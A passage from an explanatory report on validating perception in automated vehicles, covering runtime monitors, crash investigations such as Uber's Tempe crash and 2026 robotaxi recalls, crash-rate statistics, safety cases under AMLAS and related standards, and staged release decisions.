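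The delay can also be dangerous. In the van scene, the car stopped just short of the pedestrian if the brakes gripped after 0.2 seconds. If the monitor waited another 0.1 seconds for a second alarm, the car would hit the pedestrian at about 16 km/h. Waiting for five alarms would add 0.4 seconds, the delay that led to the 33 km/h collision calculated earlier. Requiring repeated alarms also makes the monitor less sensitive. If a real error triggers an alarm in 90% of checks, independently each time, only 81% of such errors trigger alarms in both of the first two checks.

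A car can avoid part of this trade-off by reacting in stages. It can ease off the accelerator at the first alarm, which does little harm if the alarm is false, and brake hard only if the alarm persists.

### From slowing down to stopping

Slowing down gives perception more time. At 30 km/h, the car in the van scene could still stop if its brakes gripped as late as 1.2 seconds after the pedestrian appeared, compared with 0.2 seconds at 50 km/h. The planner can also widen its safety margins. For example, if a monitor flags a pedestrian's estimated speed as unreliable, the planner can use the highest plausible speed towards the road.

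If the monitor can identify a faulty sensor, the fusion software can ignore its data and continue with the other sensors. Aslam and colleagues' 2026 design also includes a simpler perception program that doesn't use a neural network. It groups lidar points by distance and classifies the groups by size and shape. The car would switch to this program when the scene is unfamiliar. The researchers have not yet tested the switch, and such a program may not distinguish a pedestrian from a post.

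If a car's remaining sensors are no longer good enough for the conditions, it has to leave its ODD in a controlled way, for example by taking the next motorway exit when fog sets in. If it cannot safely get that far, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. Ferreira and colleagues note that researchers often assume a human will take over or the car will brake hard. However, a human may react too slowly, and a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel.

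Hard braking can itself cause a crash. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a level crossing or in a tunnel may be in more danger than before. Suppose a monitor triggers 3.6 unnecessary emergency stops an hour and one in a million of them causes a fatal collision. These stops alone would cause 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ fatal collisions per hour, at least 36 times the EU's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

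Braking gently from 100 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, takes about 14 seconds and 190 metres, and the car may also have to change lanes to reach the hard shoulder. During this time, it depends on an environment model that the monitor has just flagged as unreliable. Enough sensors and software must therefore keep working after the fault for the car to find a safe place to stop and reach it.

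### Validating the monitor

A monitor can miss errors, and its false alarms can cause crashes, so it needs its own validation. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes minus any it adds. Residual hazard is the hazard that remains compared with perfect perception. Availability cost is how much the monitor hinders the car in doing its job.

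Suppose perception errors would cause ten dangerous events per million kilometres. A monitor prevents seven of them but causes two new ones by braking unnecessarily, and it also interrupts 400 journeys. The net safety gain is five events, the residual hazard is five events, and the loss of availability is the 400 interruptions. A detection rate of 70% would not reflect the new dangerous events or the interruptions.

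A monitor's detection rate is hard to measure precisely because dangerous errors are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 99% of them, a team needs about 300 errors with no misses, according to the zero-failure rule. If one dangerous error occurs every 100,000 hours of driving, collecting 300 would take 30 million hours. A team can inject errors instead, as Buerkle and colleagues did, but must then show that the monitor responds to real errors in the same way.

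Guerin and colleagues also warn that a monitor's test results apply only to the perception model and ODD used in the test. This matters especially for monitors that use a detector's internal values, such as TRIM. Retraining the detector can change what those values represent, so the team has to retest the monitor and may have to retrain it too.

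## Evidence from vehicles in service

Tests and monitors miss some perception errors, which developers discover only when a vehicle in service crashes or nearly crashes. Official documents can then help establish whether sensing, fusion, interpretation or planning failed. Some of these documents are more independent than others. The NTSB itself examines the recorded data, while a US recall report is the manufacturer's account, which NHTSA publishes.

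### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and a human operator was supposed to supervise it. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
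| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

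The radar detected the woman when the car was still nearly 110 metres away, and the system reported no sensor faults. An evaluator who checked only whether the environment model contained an object at her position would have counted her as detected.

The failure began in fusion and interpretation. The radar had estimated the pedestrian's speed, but when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object. It also discarded her tracking history each time it reclassified her. Without that history, it assumed that an unknown object was stationary and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, so it never recognized that she was walking across the road.

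The specification was also incomplete, because according to the NTSB the design did not consider pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The software could have predicted the woman's crossing from her speed only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did. Uber could have foreseen such crossings, because the median had signs against crossing there. A later count found 66 pedestrians on that stretch in a day, though a nearby musical event probably raised the number.

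The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but its planning stage then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision without braking at more than 7 metres per second squared. It couldn't, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

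Police found that the car could decelerate at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. Based on the recorded speeds, it was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. If it had braked fully at that moment, and the brakes had gripped after 0.2 seconds, it would have hit her at about 15 mph.

Uber had also switched off the emergency braking system that Volvo had built into the car. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors and a constant walking speed, so they may be optimistic. The human operator was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

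Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. By the zero-failure rule, that many trips without such a crash would show only that the crash rate is below about one in 17,000 trips. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake even when braking can only make a collision less severe. Fortune (2019) reports that, according to Uber, the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber had already studied this crash in detail, so its claim is weak evidence of how the software would respond to other unusual pedestrians.

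### Floodwater and smoke

Two recalls in 2026 involved hazards that do not fit easily into a list of road users. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reports that on 20 April an empty taxi reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The taxi detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

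Since the taxi detected the water, the failure came later, in interpretation or planning. Waymo's report does not establish which. The environment model may have lacked an estimate of the water's depth, which a camera or lidar cannot easily measure from the surface. Or the model may have contained enough information, and the planner wrongly treated slowing down as sufficient. Only the first would be a perception error, but in either case the system would pass a test that checked only whether it detected the water.

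On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the ODD as a first remedy, using weather controls and map changes to restrict driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May. Later that month, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*, Waymo paused service in six cities after videos showed two of its taxis stopping in floodwater in Atlanta. The first restrictions had therefore not kept every taxi out of floodwater, though it is unclear from the article whether they applied to the roads in Atlanta.

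Zoox recalled its software after one of its empty taxis drove into a fire scene on 20 June. The Next Web's *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* reports that this happened in Las Vegas. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox says that heavy smoke hid the scene and that nobody had closed the road with cones. The taxi entered, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote operator. Nobody was injured.

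Zoox describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", so the environment model was at fault. The sensors may have recorded usable signs of the smoke, since the remedy changed only the software. But the update could also work by making the taxi more cautious when its sensor data is poor. Zoox's report doesn't give enough detail to determine which explanation is right.

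Zoox released the update on 15 July, 25 days after the incident. Driving day and night, all 105 taxis would have completed only 63,000 hours in that time, and Zoox had found no other event of this kind. It therefore could not have relied on ordinary driving to show that the update worked, and would have needed recorded, simulated or staged smoke. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the week before the recall, the top US vehicle safety official had complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders.

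Other recalls show errors at different points in the software. Zoox reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* that a taxi moving at less than 0.5 metres per second might not detect a person lying right beside it, which is a false negative. Waymo's recall for passing stopped school buses points to an error in interpretation or planning, because the company states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional as the taxis drove past. Another Waymo recall, which NHTSA (2026) acknowledged in June, covers 3,871 systems that may drive into closed motorway construction zones.

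### Tesla's software in reduced visibility

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns a runtime monitor as well as the cameras. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that relies only on cameras and requires human supervision. Its runtime monitor, the "degradation detection system", is supposed to recognise when conditions such as glare or dust have impaired the cameras and to warn the driver.

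NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the person killed was a pedestrian. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor either failed to recognise the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed other crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

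This evidence suggests that sensing failed and that the monitor did not report the failure. A monitor that judges visibility from the same camera images as the detector it checks can fail for the same reason. A driver who receives no warning may assume that the system is working normally.

Tesla started developing an improved monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the new version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels had prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, so NHTSA believes some may be missing from the count.

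In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The upgrade does not mean that it has found a defect. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July, the agency asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. It also requests the material behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone.

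The agency also asks for Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode, which is needed to calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes. Mileage in fog, glare and dust would be more useful, because most of the total mileage is driven in conditions where the alleged defect could not appear.

### Unnecessary braking

Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* summarises a TechCrunch investigation, published in September 2026, that used data from the US workplace safety agency. The investigation found that Waymo and Zoox vehicles had injured dozens of the companies' test drivers in the previous year. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there. The injuries included sprains and whiplash.

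The data are incomplete because the agency requires companies to report only some injuries. They also omit the hours driven, so nobody can use them to calculate an injury rate and compare it with the EU's indicative limit. They do show that false positives cause injuries, including in cars with lidar and radar as well as cameras.

Unnecessary stops can have causes other than ghost objects. Engadget cites research from the University of California, Irvine, which found that automated vehicles often stop dangerously for harmless objects at the side of the road. In such a case the object list can be correct, and the error is in judging whether the object matters. Zoox contractors also described sudden stops when the software shut down, which is a malfunction rather than a perception error. To decide what to fix, a developer has to check each hard stop against a recording of the scene and the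 environment model at that moment.

Rear-end collisions may be a sign of needless braking, but they can have other causes. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and other incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB's figures don't include how many of those test cars had braked unexpectedly or how many of the drivers behind were following too closely.

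NHTSA investigated unexpected braking in Teslas for four years, according to Engadget. False positives are a safety problem as well as a matter of comfort, as Uber's one-second delay shows. The company meant the delay to prevent needless emergency braking, but it also suppressed braking that was needed.

### Limits on hours and weather

A company's restrictions on where and when its vehicles drive can reveal a weakness it already knows about. On 3 October 2026, Elon Musk announced that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin would run until 11 p.m. instead of 10 p.m. Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* quotes his post on X, which described the main problem as "trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". According to Digital Trends' *Elon Musk says Tesla Robotaxi still struggles to see pets at night*, the service ran until midnight when it opened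 in June 2025, so the extended hours are still shorter than the original ones.

In a reply, Musk added that ordinary cameras can see very well in the dark once AI has analysed the photon counts. IT之家's *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点，正着力攻克夜间宠物识别难题* (2026), a Chinese news report, contrasts this with the manual for Tesla's Cybercab, which warns that poor light limits the cameras' performance. Both can be true, because better processing can extract more information from a dark image but can't recover light that never reached the sensor. Tesla made a similar claim about glare in April 2025, and almost a year later NHTSA still did not know which cars had the new processing.

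Musk's remarks are about pets and don't establish that the cars miss pedestrians, who are much larger. But a child in dark clothing also offers little contrast at night, so an evaluator would want night-time detection rates for objects of several sizes and colours.

Waymo's taxis, which don't rely on cameras alone, run around the clock. This is some evidence that the company is confident in how they perform at night, although one killed a cat late one night in 2025. The death alone doesn't show that the lidar missed the cat, because a taxi may be unable to avoid an animal that runs out from under a parked car, even if it detects the animal at once. Similarly, Tesla reported that a dog hit by one of its robotaxis in September 2025 had suddenly run into the road.

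The absence of a restriction is much weaker evidence. Uber excluded heavy rain and accumulated snow from its tests in Tempe but set no limits for darkness. A company may also restrict its hours because of staffing or demand, so a restriction is informative mainly when the company attributes it to perception, as Musk did.

### Crash comparisons

Crash statistics for whole fleets look favourable for Waymo and less so for Tesla. Engadget gives these figures:

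| Fleet | Source of the figure | Result compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers | About 65% fewer crashes in 2025 |
| Waymo | Waymo | 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries |
| Tesla robotaxis in Austin | Not named | More crashes during the rollout |

Engadget does not report the miles driven, the human benchmark or an uncertainty range for any of these figures. The two Waymo figures can both be correct because they count different outcomes. If other drivers often hit a fleet's cars at low speed, the fleet can have a modestly lower overall crash rate than human drivers and a much lower rate of serious injuries.

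An estimated reduction in crashes is less certain when it is based on fewer crashes. If human drivers would have had 50 serious crashes over the same distance and the fleet had three, the reduction is 94%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 99%. If human drivers would have had only 17 and the fleet had one, the reduction is again 94%, but the lower end of the interval drops to 67%. Deaths are rarer still, which is why the RAND calculation gave a figure of hundreds of millions of miles.

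The human benchmark also has to cover the same roads and hours as the robotaxis. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles before 11 p.m. and three after, and do a tenth of their driving after 11 p.m., so their average is 1.2. A robotaxi that stops at 11 p.m. and has one injury crash per million miles is no safer than human drivers before 11 p.m., but it would look 17% safer when compared with their average. Including minor crashes can bias the comparison against robotaxis, because human drivers often don't report them, while robotaxi companies in the US have to report many of theirs. If the comparison with Tesla's robotaxis included minor crashes without correcting for this, it could make them look worse than they are.

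An average over many months can also hide a fault introduced by one software release. Waymo's school-bus recall applies to software released from 20 August 2025 and replaced on 5 November, 77 days later. If a fault made one kind of crash ten times as frequent during those 77 days, and the fleet drove the same distance every day, the annual rate would be only 2.9 times the normal rate. The next release may have different faults, so fleet miles driven on earlier software, like test hours, are not automatically evidence about the new release.

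Even a precisely known crash rate would measure the safety of the whole vehicle in its ODD, not the accuracy of its environment model. A cautious planner can make up for late detections, and other drivers can swerve to avoid a car that has failed to detect them. If the developer moved the car to a city where people drive more aggressively, errors that had been harmless could cause crashes.

Crash counts omit many serious failures. The Waymo taxi in San Antonio was empty, the Zoox taxi stopped without injuring anyone, and Waymo reported no collisions while its taxis were illegally passing school buses. In its Tesla investigation, NHTSA defined a crash as requiring a physical impact, so a test driver's whiplash would not count if the car braked for a nonexistent object and touched nothing. To learn about perception from a fleet, an evaluator therefore has to count these events separately and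 measure the distance driven in the conditions that caused them.

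## Assembling the safety case and deciding on release

Test results and fleet statistics each cover only some errors in some conditions, so neither alone can show that an environment model is safe enough. Developers combine them in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that such an argument is valid only while its stated context and assumptions hold.

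### One branch in full

A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "the car is acceptably safe in this city". The argument divides this claim into smaller ones until evidence such as a test report can support each one directly. It also relies on assumptions, which are statements the developer does not prove. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims, evidence and assumptions. An assessor then looks for defeaters, facts that would make a claim false or its evidence worthless.

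Suppose a developer claims that a car detects pedestrians early enough at night in rain. The ODD consists of lit city streets, with speeds of up to 50 km/h and up to 10 millimetres of rain per hour. If perception and brakes together need 0.5 seconds and the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared on a wet road, then

stopping distance = 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 5) ≈ 26 m

The developer therefore requires any visible pedestrian near the car's path to be in the environment model by the time the car is 30 metres away. (People who step out from behind a van at a shorter distance need a separate branch, in which the car slows down in advance.)

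The branch also needs a permitted failure rate. Suppose the developer adopts the EU's indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and allots a tenth of it to this branch. Rainy nights make up 3% of driving time, and on such nights the car meets 20 relevant pedestrians an hour. If it detects one in 10,000 of them too late, the rate is

20 × 0.0001 × 0.03 = 6 × 10⁻⁵ late detections per hour of driving

To stay within 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, no more than one late detection in 6,000 may kill someone.

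| Sub-claim | Evidence | Weakest assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 metres is early enough | Braking tests on wet roads | The car can brake at 5 m/s² everywhere in the ODD | A worn road surface that allows only 4 m/s² |
| The test data represent rainy nights | Counts of recordings by rainfall, street lighting and clothing | The labellers found every pedestrian | A thermal camera shows people who have no label |
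| The car detects at most one pedestrian in 10,000 too late | 30,000 encounters without a late detection | The encounters are independent and resemble those in service | Late detections cluster under one type of street lamp |
| At most one late detection in 6,000 is fatal | Simulations with realistic delays | Simulated pedestrians move like real ones | More near misses on the road than the simulation predicted |
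| The car recognises rain that is too heavy for it | Monitor tests in heavier rain and with wet sensor covers | The monitor still works when the camera is impaired | A drive through a downpour without an alarm |
| The other claims remain true in service | Logs of rainfall and late detections | The logs include pedestrians whom the model missed | A complaint about a near miss that is not in the logs |

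The sub-claims depend on one another. If the labellers overlooked people in dark coats, late detections of those people cannot be counted, so the 30,000 successful encounters are weaker evidence than they seem.

The sub-claims also differ in how directly a developer can test them. Collecting 30,000 encounters takes about 1,500 hours of driving on rainy nights, which is feasible for a test fleet. Showing on the road that at most one late detection in 6,000 is fatal would take about 18,000 late detections without a death. At the permitted rate of late detections, that would require 180 million encounters, or 9 million hours of driving on rainy nights. This part of the branch must therefore rely on simulation, and an assessor should examine it most closely.

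### What the standards and AMLAS require

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, developed a method at the University of York for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. It has six stages:

| Stage | What the developer produces | Example for rainy nights |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The component's role, its operating conditions and the safety requirements allocated to it | Detect pedestrians by 30 metres |
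| Requirements | Measurable limits for performance and robustness | At most one late detection in 10,000, at every permitted rainfall |
| Data | Requirements for relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy, with a record of how the data meet them | Images from the car's own camera position, with enough dark clothing |
| Training | A log of design choices and the results of internal tests | Why the team chose this network and confidence threshold |
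| Verification | Results on data that had no influence on training | Recordings from streets and nights the developers never used |
| Deployment | Tests in the complete system and a log of known errors | Braking tests in the rain and a list of situations with late detections |

Paterson and colleagues apply the method to a stop sign detector. They require it to find signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres and translate this and other requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The detector has to maintain this score across 1,728 combinations of levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

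A detector that completely missed one sign in 20 could still meet the 95% limit, which has the same weakness as other averages over frames. Paterson and colleagues ask developers to justify the claim that the translated limits still satisfy the original requirements. For pedestrians, that justification would have to cover how long misses last.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is an international specification for AI in road vehicles. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), it complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and its lifecycle begins with a safety argument and safety requirements, followed by data and training. Developers should also derive requirements from weaknesses they discover in operation, so a late detection in service can lead to a new data requirement. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026)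 finds gaps in both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 for vehicles that use large language models, for example in dealing with delayed steering.

UL 4600 covers the whole autonomous vehicle. *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* (Wäschle, Thaler and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a claim-based standard for vehicles that drive without human intervention. The standard requires developers to track safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case still hold, but it does not prescribe a particular test or passing score.

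AMLAS is weaker on monitoring in service. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises it for focusing mainly on development, although that paper proposes a competing framework. AMLAS requires an argument that the component will remain safe in operation, but a developer needs to add the fleet measurements to test it. AMLAS also covers only the learned component. The same university's SACE guidance, described in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*, covers the complete system in its environment.

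### SMIRK, a published safety case

Carmakers rarely publish their safety cases, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. A radar reports objects that the car could hit within four seconds, and a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then rejects objects that look unlike the training data, to prevent unnecessary braking.

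The group followed AMLAS and produced all 34 documents and data sets it prescribes. Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 images with people and shapes that the developers had not used.

| Result on the verification images | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
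| Five-frame sequences with at least two misses within 80 m | 1% in the requirements, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network needed the safety cage to meet the limit for false positives, but the cage also rejected real pedestrians. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system met all requirements. However, their written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, while their results table applies a limit of 3%, and the system with its safety cage meets only the 3% limit.

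According to the published counts, the cage caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres. Of these, 2,546 involved a construction worker, one of three human figures in the verification data. Each figure appears in about 29,000 images at this distance, so the cage rejected the worker in roughly 9% of them. This exceeds the 7% limit for missed pedestrians, but averaging over all three figures hides it. The cage was trained on people in casual and business clothes, so it probably treated the worker's clothing as unfamiliar. The group checked the limits separately for the child but reports no such check for the worker.

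In 25 simulated drives with pedestrians, the system started braking as soon as the radar reported a possible collision, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two drives. In one, the car had slowed only from 16 metres per second at the start to 15.99 on impact, so the brakes can hardly have taken effect. A detector can therefore meet its requirement even when the car cannot avoid the crash.

SMIRK's ODD consists of rural roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. In its tests, the system missed 22% of "occluded" pedestrians, who were cut off by the edge of the image rather than hidden behind a vehicle. The only other objects were simple shapes such as cones and cubes. SMIRK therefore provides a pattern for the rainy-night branch but no evidence for it. It also shows how much work even a narrow claim requires. Because the group published its data, outsiders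 can find weaknesses like the two above.

### Arguing towards a decision already made

The main objection to safety cases is that a company can decide to release a vehicle first and then assemble an argument for doing so. If managers ask for supporting evidence, engineers will find it more easily than defeaters. This happened with the British Nimrod, a military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people. An official review found that those responsible for its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. SMIRK's two different limits may be a mistake, but a company under pressure could loosen a limit in the same way after a disappointing result.

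One remedy is independent assessment, by someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the release and who has access to the raw results. SMIRK's verifiers were separate from its developers, but they worked for a project partner and co-authored the paper. Access can be difficult because, as Troubitsyna and colleagues report, companies treat their training data as a competitive advantage.

A company can also keep a permanent record of evidence against its claims. For each possible defeater (a reason a claim may not hold), the company records who raised it, who closed it and why. If the company also sets every limit before testing and records later changes, an assessor can see when a limit has been raised, for example from 1% to 3%.

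Leading indicators provide a further check because they measure problems before anyone is hurt. In the rainy-night branch, the developer predicts at most one late detection in 10,000 encounters, or two in 20,000. Suppose the fleet records eight in 20,000. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the probability of a result at least that bad would be about 0.1%, so the developer would have to withdraw the claim even if no crash had occurred.

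None of these remedies removes the commercial pressure to release. A company can still hire a lenient assessor or choose indicators that are easy to meet. Logs also omit any pedestrian whom every sensor missed. The remedies help most if the company commits in advance to what it will do when a result contradicts the safety case.

### What a change invalidates

A safety case applies to a particular version of a vehicle in a particular place. Troubitsyna and colleagues argue that developers of autonomous systems have to update the case continuously and analyse which parts of it each change affects.

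| Change | Evidence that no longer holds | Tests to repeat | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Error rates, calibration, error correlation, and results for monitors that use the network's internal values | Recorded scenes, injected faults, monitor tests and critical track tests | Wet-road braking tests and sensor hardware tests |
| New camera | Results from the old camera's images, alignment with other sensors, and stated uncertainties used in fusion | New recordings across the ODD; tests with glare, water, dirt and delays; tests of the complete system | Braking tests and, with late fusion, separate radar and lidar results |
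| New city | The ODD description, the list of triggering conditions and their frequencies | Local drives, including unfamiliar vehicles, signs and clothing; a new risk calculation | Hardware tests and track tests for conditions that both cities share |

A retrained network can perform better on average and still be less safe in some conditions. Suppose the old version missed 100 of 10,000 pedestrians in a test set and the new one misses 80. If 30 of those 80 are pedestrians the old version found, and most of them wear raincoats, the new version may be worse on rainy nights. The developer should therefore run both versions on the same recordings and examine every new miss. The developer also needs some new recordings, because repeatedly adjusting a network to the same test data gradually turns that data into training data.

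Deploying a car in another city can increase the risk even if the software performs as before in each condition. Suppose the car detects one pedestrian in 100,000 too late in most conditions and one in 1,000 on rainy nights. If the share of encounters on rainy nights is 5% in the new city instead of 1%, the overall rate of late detections triples.

The operating domain can also change without any decision by the developer. Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that such shifts over time can produce situations nobody considered during design. For example, a new type of delivery robot on the pavement could make part of the safety case out of date even if the car has not changed.

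### Releasing in stages

A developer can limit the harm from an undiscovered weakness by releasing a new version gradually. The developer can start in shadow mode, where the new network processes live sensor data while a human or the previous version controls the car. The new network's errors endanger nobody, but the test does not show how the car would have responded to them. The developer can next use a few cars with safety drivers, then driverless cars in a small area and good weather. The area, hours and weather can be extended as evidence accumulates.

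Troubitsyna and colleagues use the term "bootstrapping" for building confidence from a growing distance without a crash. The zero-failure rule shows how slow a cautious version of this would be. If the cars have driven N hours without a dangerous failure and the next stage lasts M hours, then with 95% confidence

expected failures in the next stage ≤ 3M / N

A stage as long as all previous driving could therefore bring up to three expected failures. To keep expected failures at 0.3 or less, each stage may add only a tenth of the hours driven so far. Growing from 100,000 to a million hours would take 25 such stages, compared with four if the developer doubled the total each time. Even a million hours without a death would show only that the death rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 30 times the EU's indicative figure.

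Releasing in stages limits exposure but cannot replace the evidence needed before release. Staging is more useful with leading indicators such as late detections, which are much more common than deaths and can give reason to stop an expansion sooner. Because an update can restart the count, it is hard to justify combining frequent updates with rapid expansion.

### Go, restricted go or no-go

Before deciding on release, the developer should freeze the software version and the limits it must meet. The independent assessor then reviews each claim and each open defeater.

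| Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Go | The evidence supports every claim for this version and ODD, no serious defeater is open, and the developer can monitor the fleet and stop it quickly |
| Restricted go | A claim fails or lacks evidence only in conditions that the car can reliably recognise and avoid, or in which a lower speed makes the claim true |
| No-go | The risk exceeds the acceptance criterion, a serious defeater affects the whole ODD, the car cannot recognise the dangerous condition, or the assessor cannot examine the evidence |

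Suppose the braking tests in the rainy-night branch show that the car can decelerate at only 4 metres per second squared on some streets. It then needs 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so detection at 30 metres is too late. The developer could restrict the car to 40 km/h on rainy nights, which reduces the stopping distance to 21 metres. The safety case must then also claim that the car always recognises a wet road. If the developer cannot support that claim, it can apply the lower limit every night.

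A named executive should sign the release decision and take responsibility for the remaining risk. The project manager should not decide alone, because the project's schedule and budget depend on the decision. The assessor should be able to block a release but not to order one. Where the law requires approval, the authority also has to agree. Naming a responsible person may meet resistance. SMIRK's industrial partners were so worried about liability that the group largely removed the record of who had contributed what, even though the system was never meant for a real car.

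The release decision should also include the conditions for reversing it, such as a certain number of late detections or a single pedestrian missing from the logs. If one of these conditions is met, the staff who monitor the fleet should be able to restrict or stop the fleet without waiting for the executive. To resume service, the developer has to correct the safety case and repeat the release procedure.
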